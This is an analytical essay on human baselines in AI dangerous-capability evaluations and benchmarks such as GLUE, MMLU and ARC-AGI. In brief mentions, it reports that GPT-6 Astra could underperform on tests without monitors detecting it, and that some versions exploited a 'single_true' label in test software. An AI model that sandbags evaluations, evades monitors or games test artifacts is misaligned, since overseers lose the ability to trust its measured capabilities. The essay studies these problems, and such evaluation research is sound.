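In February 2025, OpenAI's *Deep research System Card* still gave a medium rating to deep research, an agent that writes long reports from web sources. By the time of o3, the company considered its models "on the cusp" of the high level. Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks developers' safety claims, objected in *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals* that o3 had matched or beaten the experts on most of the biology tests. He argued that these results certainly didn't rule out the ability that the high level describes,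 and that OpenAI had not explained what results would.

The rating changed in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that could browse, run code and carry out tasks. Its results against people were mixed:

| Test | Human baseline | ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | Average 40% | Above, as was every model tested, including GPT-4o |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | Median 42%, consensus 54% | Below both |
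| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 80th percentile 63%, consensus 80% | Above the first, below the second |

In 2025 OpenAI treated the model as high risk in biology and chemistry, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice do severe harm. Each recent model had improved only a little on the one before, and the company reasoned that these small improvements could add up to cross the threshold. The model was rated high even though it scored below the experts on the harder version of ProtocolQA. In 2024 OpenAI had kept o1-preview at medium after it equalled the experts on ProtocolQA.

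So the expert baseline can't have decided the matter, and people's judgement of the model probably counted for more. Seven specialists each spent three to five hours with a version that did not refuse their requests, and rated its success on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 out of 10. They thought it could greatly help graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields, but they also found errors that could delay a moderately experienced person by months. SecureBio's testers found it roughly equal to o3, except on tasks that required combining many sources, where it was better.

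Keren Gu, a safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) that the company had activated its safeguards without definitive evidence. A colleague said that releasing the model without them would have been "deeply irresponsible". *Risky Business*, by NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised the decision as an example for other developers. Stein-Perlman noted in *ChatGPT Agent* that the agent performed much like o3, which OpenAI had released at the lower rating. OpenAI soon gave the same high rating to the reasoning model in GPT-5 (*GPT-5 System Card*).

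### The Virology Capabilities Test

The virology questions come from SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, probably the most demanding human comparison in these decisions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the design. Virologists who had or were pursuing PhDs wrote and reviewed 322 questions. Each describes a laboratory problem, sometimes with an image, and lists four to ten statements. A person or model gets credit only for picking every true statement and no false ones.

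SecureBio recruited 36 virology experts, who averaged 22.1%. An expert at the 78th percentile scored 30.8%. The scoring rule is harsh because an answer counts only if every statement in the question is judged correctly. A virologist who judges each statement correctly 80% of the time would get all six statements in a question right only about 26% of the time (0.8⁶), if the errors were independent. At 90% per statement, this would rise to 53%. A model with more than twice the experts' score may therefore be only modestly better at judging each statement.

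Models have still outscored the experts. When GPT-5.5 was tested in April 2026, it scored higher than every expert on SecureBio's fixed question sets, though its results on SecureBio's longer tasks were less conclusive. GPT-6 Astra scored 55.78% on the virology questions in OpenAI's own run.

The human average also changed between OpenAI's reports, from 40% on 350 questions in the 2025 card to 22.1% on 322 questions in the 2026 card. The 2026 card uses the all-or-nothing scoring that SecureBio prefers, which may explain much of the difference. Models scored above the human average in both years, so neither figure would have changed a rating.

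### Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro

In May 2025, two months before ChatGPT agent was released, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of stronger protections against theft and misuse. It did this as a precaution because it thought the model might have dangerous biological abilities. It released the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 without these protections because it judged that Sonnet 4 remained below the "thresholds of concern".

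Stein-Perlman (2025) examined that reasoning in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*. He wrote that Anthropic attached thresholds to many of its tests but mostly didn't explain what the thresholds meant or which tests the decision rested on. Anthropic also repeatedly pointed out that Sonnet 4 was less capable than Opus 4. That is a weak argument for safety, since Opus 4 might have exceeded the capability threshold by enough that a weaker model would exceed it too.

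He also found a change in how Anthropic presented LAB-Bench, the collection that includes ProtocolQA. When writing about Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic said LAB-Bench was saturated and no longer valid for ruling out danger. It presented LAB-Bench results again for the Claude 4 models without repeating the warning.

Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds below its danger levels so that it can study a model more closely before the model reaches a danger level. The company said that Gemini 2.5 Pro didn't yet consistently help with the key steps towards a weapon, and published the model's scores on six multiple-choice tests. Stein-Perlman complained that the company gave no human scores for comparison and didn't explain what result would have changed its conclusion. Readers couldn't tell whether Google thought the model was weaker than an expert, or thought it was safe even if it was stronger.

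For AI research, Google did have a human comparison, through METR's RE-Bench. Each task is to improve some machine-learning code, scored from 0 for the starting code to 1 for a strong solution written by a human expert. Google first reported a score of about 0.15 for its model. It later recalculated the same model's score to allow several attempts and got about 0.72.

When a benchmark score is used to trigger safety measures, the better scoring method is the one that gives the model a higher score. Anthropic once planned to count a task as passed if the model succeeded in any of ten tries, arguing that a model with a 10% success rate could easily be improved. According to Stein-Perlman, by 2025 both Anthropic and OpenAI allowed only one attempt on AI research tasks.

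The effort testers put into getting a model to perform well mattered as much as the number of attempts. On part of RE-Bench, Anthropic got a score of 0.21 from an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, often called Sonnet 3.6, while METR had got 0.51 from the same model. Anthropic noted that the two scores weren't directly comparable, but the gap was ten times the improvement it measured between that model and its successor. Outside researchers who repeated some of Meta's cybersecurity tests with better methods raised one set of scores from 5% to 100%. Stein-Perlman argued that Meta's low scores hadn't shown its model to be safe, though he didn't think it was dangerous.

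### GPT-6 Astra's biology tests

OpenAI's 2026 card answers part of this criticism, because it gives a numerical threshold for each of the four tests at the high level in biology. All four thresholds are human scores:

| Test | Threshold | Where it comes from | Astra | Astra, counting refusals as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | About the 80th percentile of 36 experts | 55.78% | 63.11% |
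| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 54% | 19 PhD scientists | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 80% | Experts' consensus | 63.33% | 90.00% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% | 80th percentile of 12 PhD experts | 48.44% | 63.46% |

OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers because it trained Astra to decline many dangerous questions, and a refusal would otherwise look like ignorance. With refusals counted this way, Astra passed three of four thresholds, and OpenAI "precautionarily" treated it as high.

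Astra's result on the tacit-knowledge test depends on how refusals are scored. OpenAI gave it 90% on the 60 questions by counting the 16 it declined as correct, along with the 38 it answered correctly. If OpenAI had left out the declined questions, as SecureBio does in its own tests, Astra would have scored about 86%. It passes under either rule and fails only if refusals count as mistakes. Counting refusals as correct is sensible for a safety trigger, but comparing the 90% with earlier models' scores would suggest a large gain in knowledge that may not exist. OpenAI itself attributes the large jumps on some tests mostly to safety training.

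The baselines are less consistent than the table suggests. The 2025 card gives 54% on ProtocolQA as the experts' consensus score, while the 2026 card gives it as their 80th percentile. On the tacit-knowledge test, OpenAI uses the consensus score of 80%, although it had published an 80th percentile of 63%. With that lower threshold, Astra would have matched the baseline without any credit for refusals. If OpenAI had kept the scientists' median of 42% as the ProtocolQA threshold, Astra would have exceeded it with the credit and fallen just short without it.

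None of these choices changed the outcome. OpenAI had treated its leading models as high risk in biology since the previous summer, and only surprising results would have reversed that. It considers two of the three tests that Astra passed to be saturated or nearly so, and may retire them. It also acknowledges that laboratory studies could still change its conclusion. The human scores now confirm a rating that also has other grounds. Astra remains below the expert baseline on only one test, ProtocolQA, and that result is no longer enough to lower the rating.

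The next level up, critical, concerns models that could help an expert create a new kind of threat. OpenAI uses four tests in which the model has to predict the results of biological experiments, but no panel of scientists took the same tests for comparison. The company based its thresholds on outside advice and internal discussion, and for three of the tests it surveyed 14 outside experts. Astra scored below all four thresholds. An expert's opinion of how risky a score is may arguably be closer to what the policy needs than the expert's own test score, but it is harder for others to check.

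Low scores are reliable only if the model performs as well as it can. OpenAI found that Astra, when instructed to underperform on tests, could often do so without the company's monitors detecting it.

### The critical rating for cybersecurity

In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the critical level for cyberattacks. It cited its own tests and expert assessments. On 1 September, it concluded that Astra had reached that level.

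Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in a browser's software into working attacks. OpenAI suspected contamination, meaning that Astra's training data had included information about these flaws. In one task, Astra failed with the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different known flaw and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model, and while taking it, found two previously unreported flaws.

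OpenAI's specialists then had Astra attack a widely used browser and an operating system. They supervised for safety but were not allowed to give the model ideas or steer it. Astra broke into a test build of the browser after 29 hours and adapted the attack to the official release in another 12. It took control of the operating system within 12 hours.

The outside evidence was less clear. Irregular, a security company, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges in finding and exploiting flaws, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges. The critical level requires success against many such targets, and two successes in OpenAI's own laboratory are weak evidence of that. OpenAI chose the more cautious reading and delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened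 safeguards.

To reach this rating, OpenAI compared Astra with its previous model and with the wording of the policy, not with how a human attacker would have scored. The human experts set up the trial and judged the results. This makes the rating hard to inflate through test-taking technique, because a model that breaks into current software without help, through previously unknown flaws, has the ability in question whatever it scored on other tests.

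OpenAI's third category, AI self-improvement, still uses a human comparison, but one based on how long people took rather than how they scored. One test uses 41 real faults from OpenAI's research experiments that each took experienced staff hours or days to fix. Astra scored 78.05%, or 32 of the 41, which OpenAI judged to be below its threshold for "high".

### Anthropic's comparisons with its own models

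By late 2025, Anthropic was relying less on benchmarks. Benchmark results could no longer rule out the next level of danger for Claude Opus 4.5, so the company turned to expert judgement and a survey of its staff. It revised its policy in February 2026. According to *Section 2*, a summary of the safety assessment for Claude Mythos Preview, the new version puts less emphasis on whether a model passes or fails a set threshold and more on an overall judgement of risk.

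Several of Anthropic's later system cards start from a comparison with another model. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concludes that the model does not surpass the company's most capable one. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 makes a similar comparison, and the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 finds that model no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5.

This saves effort and is sound if the assessment of the stronger model was right. For Fable 5, that assessment was uncertain. Anthropic (2026) released the same underlying model in two configurations, Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. It treats the model as having reached CB-1, the level for help with known chemical or biological weapons, but not CB-2, which concerns new ones. Anthropic called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly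 help attackers with ample resources. If the judgement on CB-2 was wrong, a later model cleared by comparison with Fable 5 could be wrongly cleared too, even if its own test scores were accurate.

A few months earlier, in the post *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi had agreed with Anthropic's decision to release that model under ASL-3, but thought the company's process was breaking down and might not reach the right answer for Opus 5.

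### Changing the test after a model passes

In *Dangerous capability tests should be harder*, Righetti argued that developers make their tests harder as models pass the easier ones. Each new test puts the pass mark back above the model's score, so a developer can keep reporting that its model hasn't been shown to be dangerous. He worried that this leaves too little time to respond when a model passes the last test. The change to ProtocolQA fits his description, and so does OpenAI's decision to retire its older cybersecurity tests, although OpenAI also raised the risk rating in that case.

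Developers have decent reasons for replacing tests. A saturated test can't distinguish a harmless model from a dangerous one, and an old test may have leaked into the training data. Other tests turn out to be faulty. One OpenAI test asked models which of five proteins would bind to a target. OpenAI retired it after some versions of Astra worked out that only one would, from a label in the test software containing "single_true".

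Speed is another, weaker reason. When readers asked why some of o1's safety scores were lower than o1-preview's, an OpenAI employee who writes as Roon explained that the company had tested an earlier version that was worse at following instructions. *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1* quotes his defence that the tests were "more intended to certify that models are not dangerous" than to measure ability exactly. But testing a weak version does the most damage when the purpose is certification, because failure at a task by a model that can't follow the instructions is little evidence about the model that customers will use.

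A developer games a threshold if it replaces a test its model has passed and carries on as before, but not if it responds to the result by adding safeguards and then looks for a harder test to check the next level. OpenAI has done both, releasing o1-preview with a medium rating after the model matched the experts on ProtocolQA, and keeping Astra's high rating while preparing to drop tests that Astra had passed.

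An outsider can make that distinction only if the developer commits itself beforehand. Stein-Perlman asked developers to publish their results, how they interpret them and what would change their minds, and thought this should be easy. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared recent system cards with the STREAM reporting standard and urged developers to disclose more where their reporting lacked detail.

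For the most capable models, the case for release has shifted from what the models cannot do to how well their safeguards work. Buck Shlegeris, an evaluations researcher, told Transformer he expected that within a year developers would no longer be able to argue that their models lacked dangerous capabilities, and would have to show that their safeguards hold. OpenAI's case for releasing Astra already relied largely on safeguards. It reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

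## How human baselines are measured and how far they can move

The human scores in OpenAI's biology tests came from panels of 12, 19 and 36 scientists. A different panel, or another way of combining the same scientists' answers, would have produced a different pass mark. The best-known human baselines in AI research have the same weakness, and some can move by ten points or more without any change to the model.

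### GLUE and SuperGLUE

GLUE, released in 2018, is a set of nine tests of English comprehension. In several of them the system must decide whether one sentence follows from another. Nangia and Bowman (2019), in *Human vs. Muppet*, supplied the human baseline by hiring crowdworkers, people who do small tasks online for pay. Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019), in *SuperGLUE*, used almost the same method for a harder successor:

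| | GLUE | SuperGLUE |
|---|---|---|
| Practice questions | 20 | Up to 30 |
| Who went on to the real test | Workers with at least 65% right in practice | Workers at or above the median practice score |
| Test questions per task | 500 for most tasks | 100 for most tasks |
| Average pay per hour | $17 | $23.75 |
| Human answer to each question | Majority vote of five workers | Majority vote of five workers |
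| Overall human score | 87.1 | 89.8 |

The SuperGLUE column describes the tasks for which the paper collected its own human scores. The paper took the human scores for four other tasks from earlier studies.

A majority vote combines the workers' answers into a group score, like the consensus scores in OpenAI's biology tests. If five people each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, at least three of them will be right 94% of the time. Real workers tend to get the same confusing questions wrong, so the gain is smaller. But 87.1 is still a group's score, and a typical worker would presumably have scored lower alone. Comparing it with the score of a model that answers each question once therefore sets a higher bar than the phrase "human performance" suggests.

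The brief training put the workers at a disadvantage. One GLUE task is to decide whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing. BERT, a leading language model of the time, scored 72.1 and the workers 59.5 on a scale that penalises both missed and false matches. But BERT had trained on 364,000 labelled pairs, while the workers had seen 20. When Nangia and Bowman trained BERT on only 500 pairs, it scored 51.2, below the workers. They also found it hard to write short instructions that matched how the dataset's makers had labelled the pairs, so the workers may have understood the questions without knowing which answer counted as right.

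Nangia and Bowman called their baseline a conservative estimate, and their data show how far it could rise. On questions where all five workers agreed, the human score was 93.7 instead of 87.1. Some of the increase comes from dropping hard questions, since BERT's score also rose, from 80.5 to 83.5. On the task of judging whether a sentence is grammatical, the crowdworkers scored 4.9 points below a panel of linguistics PhD students in an earlier study. By July 2019 the best system had passed the overall GLUE baseline by 1.3 points, much less than the 4.9-point gap between the two groups of people on that one task.

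The choice of tasks can also affect how far people appear to lead models. Wang and colleagues ran BERT on the candidate tasks for SuperGLUE and left out several on which people had little or no lead. On one of these, judging whether two sentences are paraphrases, BERT scored 91.9% and people 84%. This selection is reasonable for a benchmark meant to leave room for progress, but it partly explains why people scored 89.8 at SuperGLUE's launch and the benchmark makers' best model scored 71.5.

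### Expert scores on MMLU and GPQA

MMLU is a multiple-choice test with questions from 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. In *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) estimated expert-level accuracy at about 89.8%. They based this on 95th-percentile human scores from the real exams behind the questions, such as about 87% for the US medical licensing exams, and did not have a panel of experts take MMLU itself. Where they had no such score, they made "an educated guess".

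Even if every guess behind it was right, the 89.8% expert baseline is the score of an imaginary committee with a top candidate for each subject, so that a doctor answers the medical questions and a lawyer the legal ones. Unspecialised crowdworkers scored 34.5%, about ten points better than random guessing. GPT-3, the largest model in the study, scored 43.9%, which was above human level by the crowdworker baseline but about half the expert baseline.

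GPQA's expert score comes from hired test-takers who had PhDs or were working towards them. They scored 65% on questions in their own fields, or 74% after discounting clear mistakes that they recognised in retrospect. Models don't usually get that allowance. Skilled people from other fields scored 34%, even though they could search the web and averaged more than half an hour per question.

The commonly cited human baseline of about 70% on GPQA Diamond, the subset that developers usually report, comes from PhD holders whom OpenAI recruited in 2024. The benchmark's makers had picked the subset's questions partly because their own experts answered them correctly, so those experts' scores would be too high to use as a baseline.

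### One panel, several human scores

ARC-AGI-2 is a set of visual puzzles. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The average test-taker scored 60%, but *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that at least two members of the public solved each task, so the human score can also be given as 100%. A model that scored 80% would be above or below human level depending on which figure is used.

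Both figures can come from the same test sessions. Between two and ten people tried each task. If each person has a chance p of solving a task, independently of the others, the chance that at least two of n people solve it is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ − n · p · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹

With p = 0.6, this gives 36% for two people, 91% for five and 99.8% for ten. Real tasks differ in difficulty, so these numbers are only a guide, but they show that scores under a "solved by someone" rule rise with the size of the panel. This rule is the human equivalent of pass@k, which credits a model if any of k attempts is right.

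Puzzle selection also accounts for some of the 100%. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that 407 people tried 1,848 candidate puzzles, many of which the makers left out of the final benchmark. The participants made 13,405 attempts, and 62% succeeded. The makers wanted to show that people without special training can solve every task. The 100% supports that claim, but it doesn't mean that any one person could solve them all.

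The older ARC-AGI-1 shows the same effect on a smaller scale. Two people scored 97% and 98% on its private tasks, and together they solved all of them. *H-ARC* (2024) later tested people recruited online. About ten people tried each public task, with three attempts each. Of the public tasks, 98.8% had at least one solver and just over 90% had at least three. The researchers expected the share with at least one solver to rise if they recruited 1,000 people per task or gave everyone unlimited attempts.

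A baseline set by the best individual also depends on how many people the researchers test. If scores follow a bell curve with an average of 60% and a standard deviation of 15 points, the best of five people will score about 77% on average, and the best of fifty about 94%. Burnell and colleagues prefer the 99th percentile to the top score because the uncertainty of a maximum is hard to estimate. In *MANBench* (2025), a test of reasoning about images and text, the "best human" is a 21-year-old student with the highest grades in the class and experience of programming competitions, who spent 14.3 hours on the test.

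### How much a small panel can tell

An average is easier to handle, but a small panel still leaves it uncertain. If n experts have an average score m and a standard deviation s, the usual 95% interval for the average of all such experts is:

m ± t · s / √n

Here t is a multiplier that depends on the sample size, about 2.8 for five people and 2.0 for fifty. If five experts average 60% with a standard deviation of 15 points, the interval is about ±19 points, so the true average could plausibly lie between 41% and 79%. With fifty experts and the same average and standard deviation, the interval is about ±4 points, or 56% to 64%.

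If a model then scores 60.1%, its developer can truthfully report that the model beat the average of these five experts by 0.1 points. But the developer can't infer that the model is better than experts in general, because another five could easily have averaged 50% or 70%. Even fifty experts would be far too few to establish such a small lead. The developer would need about 86,000 experts to narrow the interval to ±0.1 points.

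The questions are also a sample. On RTE, one of the tasks in SuperGLUE, people scored 93.6% on 500 questions, and the choice of questions alone adds an uncertainty of about ±2 points. ST-MoE-32B scored 93.5% on the same task and Google's PaLM scored 94.1%. A leaderboard puts one system just below people and the other just above, but both gaps are smaller than that uncertainty. The perfect human score on COPA, a SuperGLUE task about cause and effect, comes from 100 questions. A panel with a true error rate of 3% would get all 100 right about one time in twenty.

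Sampling error also matters for a rule-out test. If a developer considers a model safe when it scores below 60%, but the true expert average is 50%, it could clear a model that scores 55% and is already better than a typical expert. The developer could guard against this by using the bottom of the confidence interval as its threshold, but this would produce more false positives. It would then have a reason to pay for a larger panel, since more experts would narrow the interval and raise the threshold.

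### Challenges to superhuman claims, and a way to test them

In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, Simone Tedeschi and colleagues reviewed records of how researchers had obtained the human scores for SuperGLUE's ten tasks, including two diagnostic ones, and for two versions of SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test. The best systems had outscored people on six of the SuperGLUE tasks and both versions of SQuAD, but people and systems had mostly answered different questions. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, the human score came from 3% of the test set.

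The methods for combining answers also varied. Most SuperGLUE tasks used a majority vote, but Word in Context, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, used the average of individual scores. People still scored higher, at 80% compared with 77.7% for the best of the top five systems, and a majority vote would probably have widened their lead. For the first version of SQuAD, researchers compared one arbitrary worker's answers with those of the other workers, which probably understated human performance.

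Tedeschi and colleagues rejected the superhuman claims for these reasons, but acknowledged that they had no evidence that people were still better. They recommended better training and pay for the people tested. They also asked researchers to publish each person's answers, which seems the most useful of their proposals. Anyone could then work out the average, the majority vote and the best score, so a developer would gain much less by choosing the most convenient one.

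In their 2025 position paper on human baselines, Kevin Wei and colleagues also argue that current methods are neither rigorous enough nor documented well enough to measure differences between people and models reliably. They drew up a checklist from research on measurement and AI testing and applied it to 115 published baselines.

The STREAM standard, which McCaslin and colleagues developed in consultation with 23 experts, turns some of these demands into requirements for safety reports on chemistry and biology. A developer that uses a human baseline must describe the people it tested and how it recruited them, give their performance statistics, and explain how it got them to do their best. It must also describe any differences between the human test and the model's. A developer without a human baseline must explain why one was unsuitable or impractical and offer another comparison. But these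 requirements cover only the reporting, so a developer could meet them with a weak baseline that it describes fully.

Xu, Walder and Xu (2021), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, had already shown that some claims to beat people can hold up under a stricter test. People supply the answer key for many benchmarks, so a model loses a mark when it is right and they are wrong. The researchers therefore looked for a way to compare both people and models with the true answers, even though nobody has those answers.

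They first put a ceiling on people's accuracy by looking at how often they agree. If two people are each right 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, they are both right on 81% of questions and so agree at least that often. It follows that two equally good people who agree on only 81% of questions can't be right more than 90% of the time, the square root of 81%. For K annotators, the ceiling on their average accuracy is:

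U = √[ (1/K²) · Σᵢ Σⱼ P(ℓᵢ = ℓⱼ) ]

P(ℓᵢ = ℓⱼ) is the share of questions on which annotators i and j give the same answer. The formula assumes that when one annotator is right, another is at least as likely to be right as they are overall. It also includes each annotator's agreement with themselves, which makes the ceiling too high when there are few annotators, so Xu and colleagues calculated a second version without those terms.

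L is the share of questions on which the model agrees with the annotators' combined answer. It is a lower bound on the model's accuracy if, whenever the combined answer is wrong, the model is more likely to give the right answer than any particular wrong one. If L is higher than U, the upper bound on the average annotator's accuracy, the model is more accurate than the average annotator.

On SNLI, a set of 10,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, the best model had a floor of 91.9%, while the human ceiling was 90.4%, or 87.9% by the second version. After allowing for the number of questions, Xu and colleagues calculated 99.99% confidence that the model beat the average annotator. For a model that sorted film reviews into positive and negative, the floor was 97.1% and the second ceiling 93.9%, but with only 1,821 reviews the confidence was 62%. Their method is cautious,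 so the real chance may be higher. No model passed the ceiling for sorting reviews into five grades.

This is good evidence that at least some claims to beat people don't come from a badly made baseline, but it depends on the assumption about the model's mistakes. Xu and colleagues tested their assumptions on pictures in which people and models had to name the most common colour or shape, and found that the assumptions held. But a language model trained on thousands of labels from similar annotators may have learned their mistakes too. It would then repeat their wrong answers in cases where, under the method's assumptions, it should do better.

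The certificate also covers less than the word "superhuman" suggests. It compares the model with the average individual, so a panel of five people might still outperform it. A model can also be more accurate than people on a dataset without understanding the sentences. Tedeschi and colleagues cite experiments on this kind of task in which models did surprisingly well when shown only the second sentence of each pair, because crowdworkers often used words such as "not" when writing contradictions.

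### Which way the errors push

Errors in the answer key usually favour a model that has trained on the same dataset. In one BoolQ question that Tedeschi and colleagues found, the passage says that shower gel is a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo. The question asks whether it is bad to wash one's hair with shower gel, and the key says "true". A careful reader would answer "false" and lose the mark, but a model that has picked up quirks in the labels may get it. Suppose that 5 of 100 questions have a wrong key. A person who gets 92 of the other 95 right, and also answers the faulty five correctly, scores 92%. A model that gets 91 of the 95 right but matches three of the wrong keys scores 94%, and appears to be better than the person. This advantage mostly disappears if the model has never trained on that dataset or others like it.

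Unequal time and tools can bias the comparison for or against the model. Researchers asked workers on the first version of SQuAD to answer five questions in two minutes, which lowers human scores and makes the model look better. A person who takes 14.3 hours over a test, or who has an AI assistant, sets a high baseline that makes the model look worse. Extra attempts also raise human scores. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023), another set of grid puzzles, gave people three tries at each item, while *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which uses interactive games, gave them one try at each. Burnell and colleagues ask that people and systems have the same instructions, answer format and tools. That removes some of this bias, but a time limit that is tight for a person may be generous for a model.

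Low effort lowers the human baseline, which favours the model. Workers on ReCoRD, a SuperGLUE task based on news articles, earned an average of $3.60 an hour, and Tedeschi and colleagues suspected that this contributed to the large gap between people and systems. Unpaid volunteers may have even less reason to persist with a hard question, unless they enjoy the task. Better pay doesn't remove the problem. Participants in the ARC-AGI-3 study received at least $115 for a 90-minute session and $5 for each game they solved, yet a few rushed through with little effort and often abandoned hard games to try more of the easy ones. The bonus may have encouraged this, since it was the same for easy and hard games.

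Researchers can screen out people who don't try, but strict screening raises the baseline. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* included "minimal tasks" as attention checks, to identify participants who weren't trying or hadn't followed the instructions. Such checks should exclude few people who make an honest attempt. In practice, SuperGLUE's rule removed everyone below the median, including people who tried hard but were worse at the task.

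A low human baseline makes a milestone easier to reach, but it is the cautious choice for a safety trigger because the developer has to investigate earlier. A developer that wanted to avoid its own safety rules would have reason to raise the baseline by paying its experts well, giving them plenty of time and using their combined answers, all of which would also look like careful research.

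## Combining many attempts or models: ensembles, repeated sampling and harnesses

The human score on SuperGLUE was higher than a typical worker's because, on most tasks, five people voted on each answer. A developer can similarly run one model many times, or run several models, and submit one combined answer. It can also change the harness, including the model's memory and the tools it can use. Each of these methods can raise a score above a human baseline without changing the underlying models.

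### What voting and retrying do to a score

Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly with probability p each time, and its attempts are independent. If it answers k times, where k is odd, and submits the majority answer, the chance that the submitted answer is right is:

M(k) = Σ C(k, j) · pʲ · (1 − p)ᵏ⁻ʲ, summed over j from (k + 1)/2 to k

C(k, j) is the number of ways to choose which j of the k attempts are right. For three attempts the formula reduces to p³ + 3p²(1 − p), which is 65% when p is 0.6 and 35% when p is 0.4. Voting therefore raises a model's accuracy on questions it usually gets right and lowers it on questions it usually gets wrong.

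Pass@k is more generous, because it counts a question as solved if any of the k attempts is right. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so all k fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, and:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

This rises with k on every question that the model has any chance of answering.

Now take a benchmark of 100 such questions with a human baseline of 65%. The model has a 0.6 chance on 50 of the questions, 0.9 on 30 and 0.1 on the other 20. The table gives the number it can expect to get right:

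| Questions | Chance per attempt | One attempt | Majority of 25 | Pass@25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.6 | 30 | 42.3 | 50.0 |
| 30 | 0.9 | 27 | 30.0 | 30.0 |
| 20 | 0.1 | 2 | 0.0 | 18.6 |
| All 100 | | 59 | 72.3 | 98.6 |

The model scores six points below the human baseline with one attempt per question and seven points above it with 25 votes. Five votes would bring it to 64%, just below the baseline, and seven would put it above. Most of the gain comes from the 50 questions that the model answered correctly slightly more than half the time. Voting removes the two points that single attempts gained by luck on the hard questions, and no number of votes can raise the score above 80%.

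The 99% is harder to interpret because someone has to pick out the right answer from the 25 attempts. On a yes-or-no question, that person would need to know the answer already, and tossing a coin would also score almost 100% on pass@25. Even on questions with four options, random guessing scores 94% on pass@10. The measure makes sense only where the user can check each attempt, for example by running a program's tests.

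When a question has many possible answers, the correct answer can win the vote even if a model gives it only 30% of the time, as long as the wrong answers are all different. It loses if 40% of the attempts give the same wrong answer.

### Why repeated mistakes limit the gain

A model's average score doesn't reliably predict how much it will gain from extra attempts. The model in the example averages 59%. If it had that same chance on every question, voting over 25 attempts would raise its score to about 82%, and its pass@5 would be 99%. In the example, the figures are only 72% and 88% because failures cluster on the same hard questions. A model that has failed a question four times is probably bad at that question, so its chance of succeeding on a fifth attempt is lower than its average score.

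Published results for SRE-Bench, which tests whether models can work out what a program does without its source code, show how much repeated attempts can raise a score. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of the tasks in a single attempt and 68.7% within four. If all tasks were equally hard and the attempts independent, four attempts would have solved 96%, so Sol presumably fails some tasks almost every time. GPT-6 Astra went from 88.0% to 99.2%, so there were few tasks that it failed repeatedly. Even with four attempts, Sol scored 19 points below Astra's single-attempt result.

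Combining models helps more if they make different mistakes. Five models that are each right 80% of the time, with independent errors, reach 94% by majority vote. But suppose all five learned the same misconception from the web and get the same 10% of questions wrong. If each is still right 80% of the time overall and their other errors are independent, the vote reaches only 89%, and adding more models with the same misconception cannot raise it above 90%.

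### SQuAD, SuperGLUE and MMLU

Developers were combining models' answers to pass human baselines long before today's chatbots. The first systems to pass the human score on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, were ensembles entered in 2018. An ensemble costs several times as much to run as one of its members, so a company that deployed a single member to save money would have been selling a weaker system than the one that passed the human score.

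SuperGLUE allows a cleaner comparison because the same developer published scores for both a single model and an ensemble. In January 2021, Microsoft reported that a single copy of its 1.5-billion-parameter language model DeBERTa scored 89.9, against the human baseline of 89.8. An ensemble of DeBERTa models scored 90.3, a half-point lead over people that Microsoft called a "decent margin". The single model also beat the baseline, so ensembling only widened the lead from 0.1 to 0.5 points.

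Both leads were too small to mean much, since such scores can shift widely with different questions or workers. Comparing the ensemble with the workers' majority votes was arguably fairer, because the other comparison set a single model against a panel of five.

Microsoft's announcement said that the model was "by no means" reaching human-level intelligence in language, since people can solve a new task with little or no demonstration. A Google system, T5 + Meena, also passed the baseline at about the same time, according to VentureBeat. Sam Bowman of New York University, one of the researchers behind SuperGLUE, told the site that the benchmark could detect little further progress. A buyer can therefore learn almost nothing from an ensemble's 0.4-point gain on such a test.

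Google's claim that Gemini Ultra had passed human experts on MMLU relied on a score obtained by sampling 32 answers per question. The expert baseline of 89.8% is an estimate based on people who sat each exam once. Sampling 32 answers takes roughly 32 times as much computing as sampling one, and a user normally gets one answer. Google could fairly claim that a system built around Gemini Ultra had passed the estimate, but a claim about the model's ordinary answers should use its score without the extra samples.

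### ARC-AGI before the games

The ARC-AGI puzzles suit repeated attempts unusually well because each one includes examples that a system can use to partly check its attempts. The system can write a short program for the rule it suspects, run it on the input grid of each example pair, and discard it if the result doesn't match the output grid. A program that fits the examples may still be wrong, but the check lets the system choose among thousands of attempts without knowing the answer.

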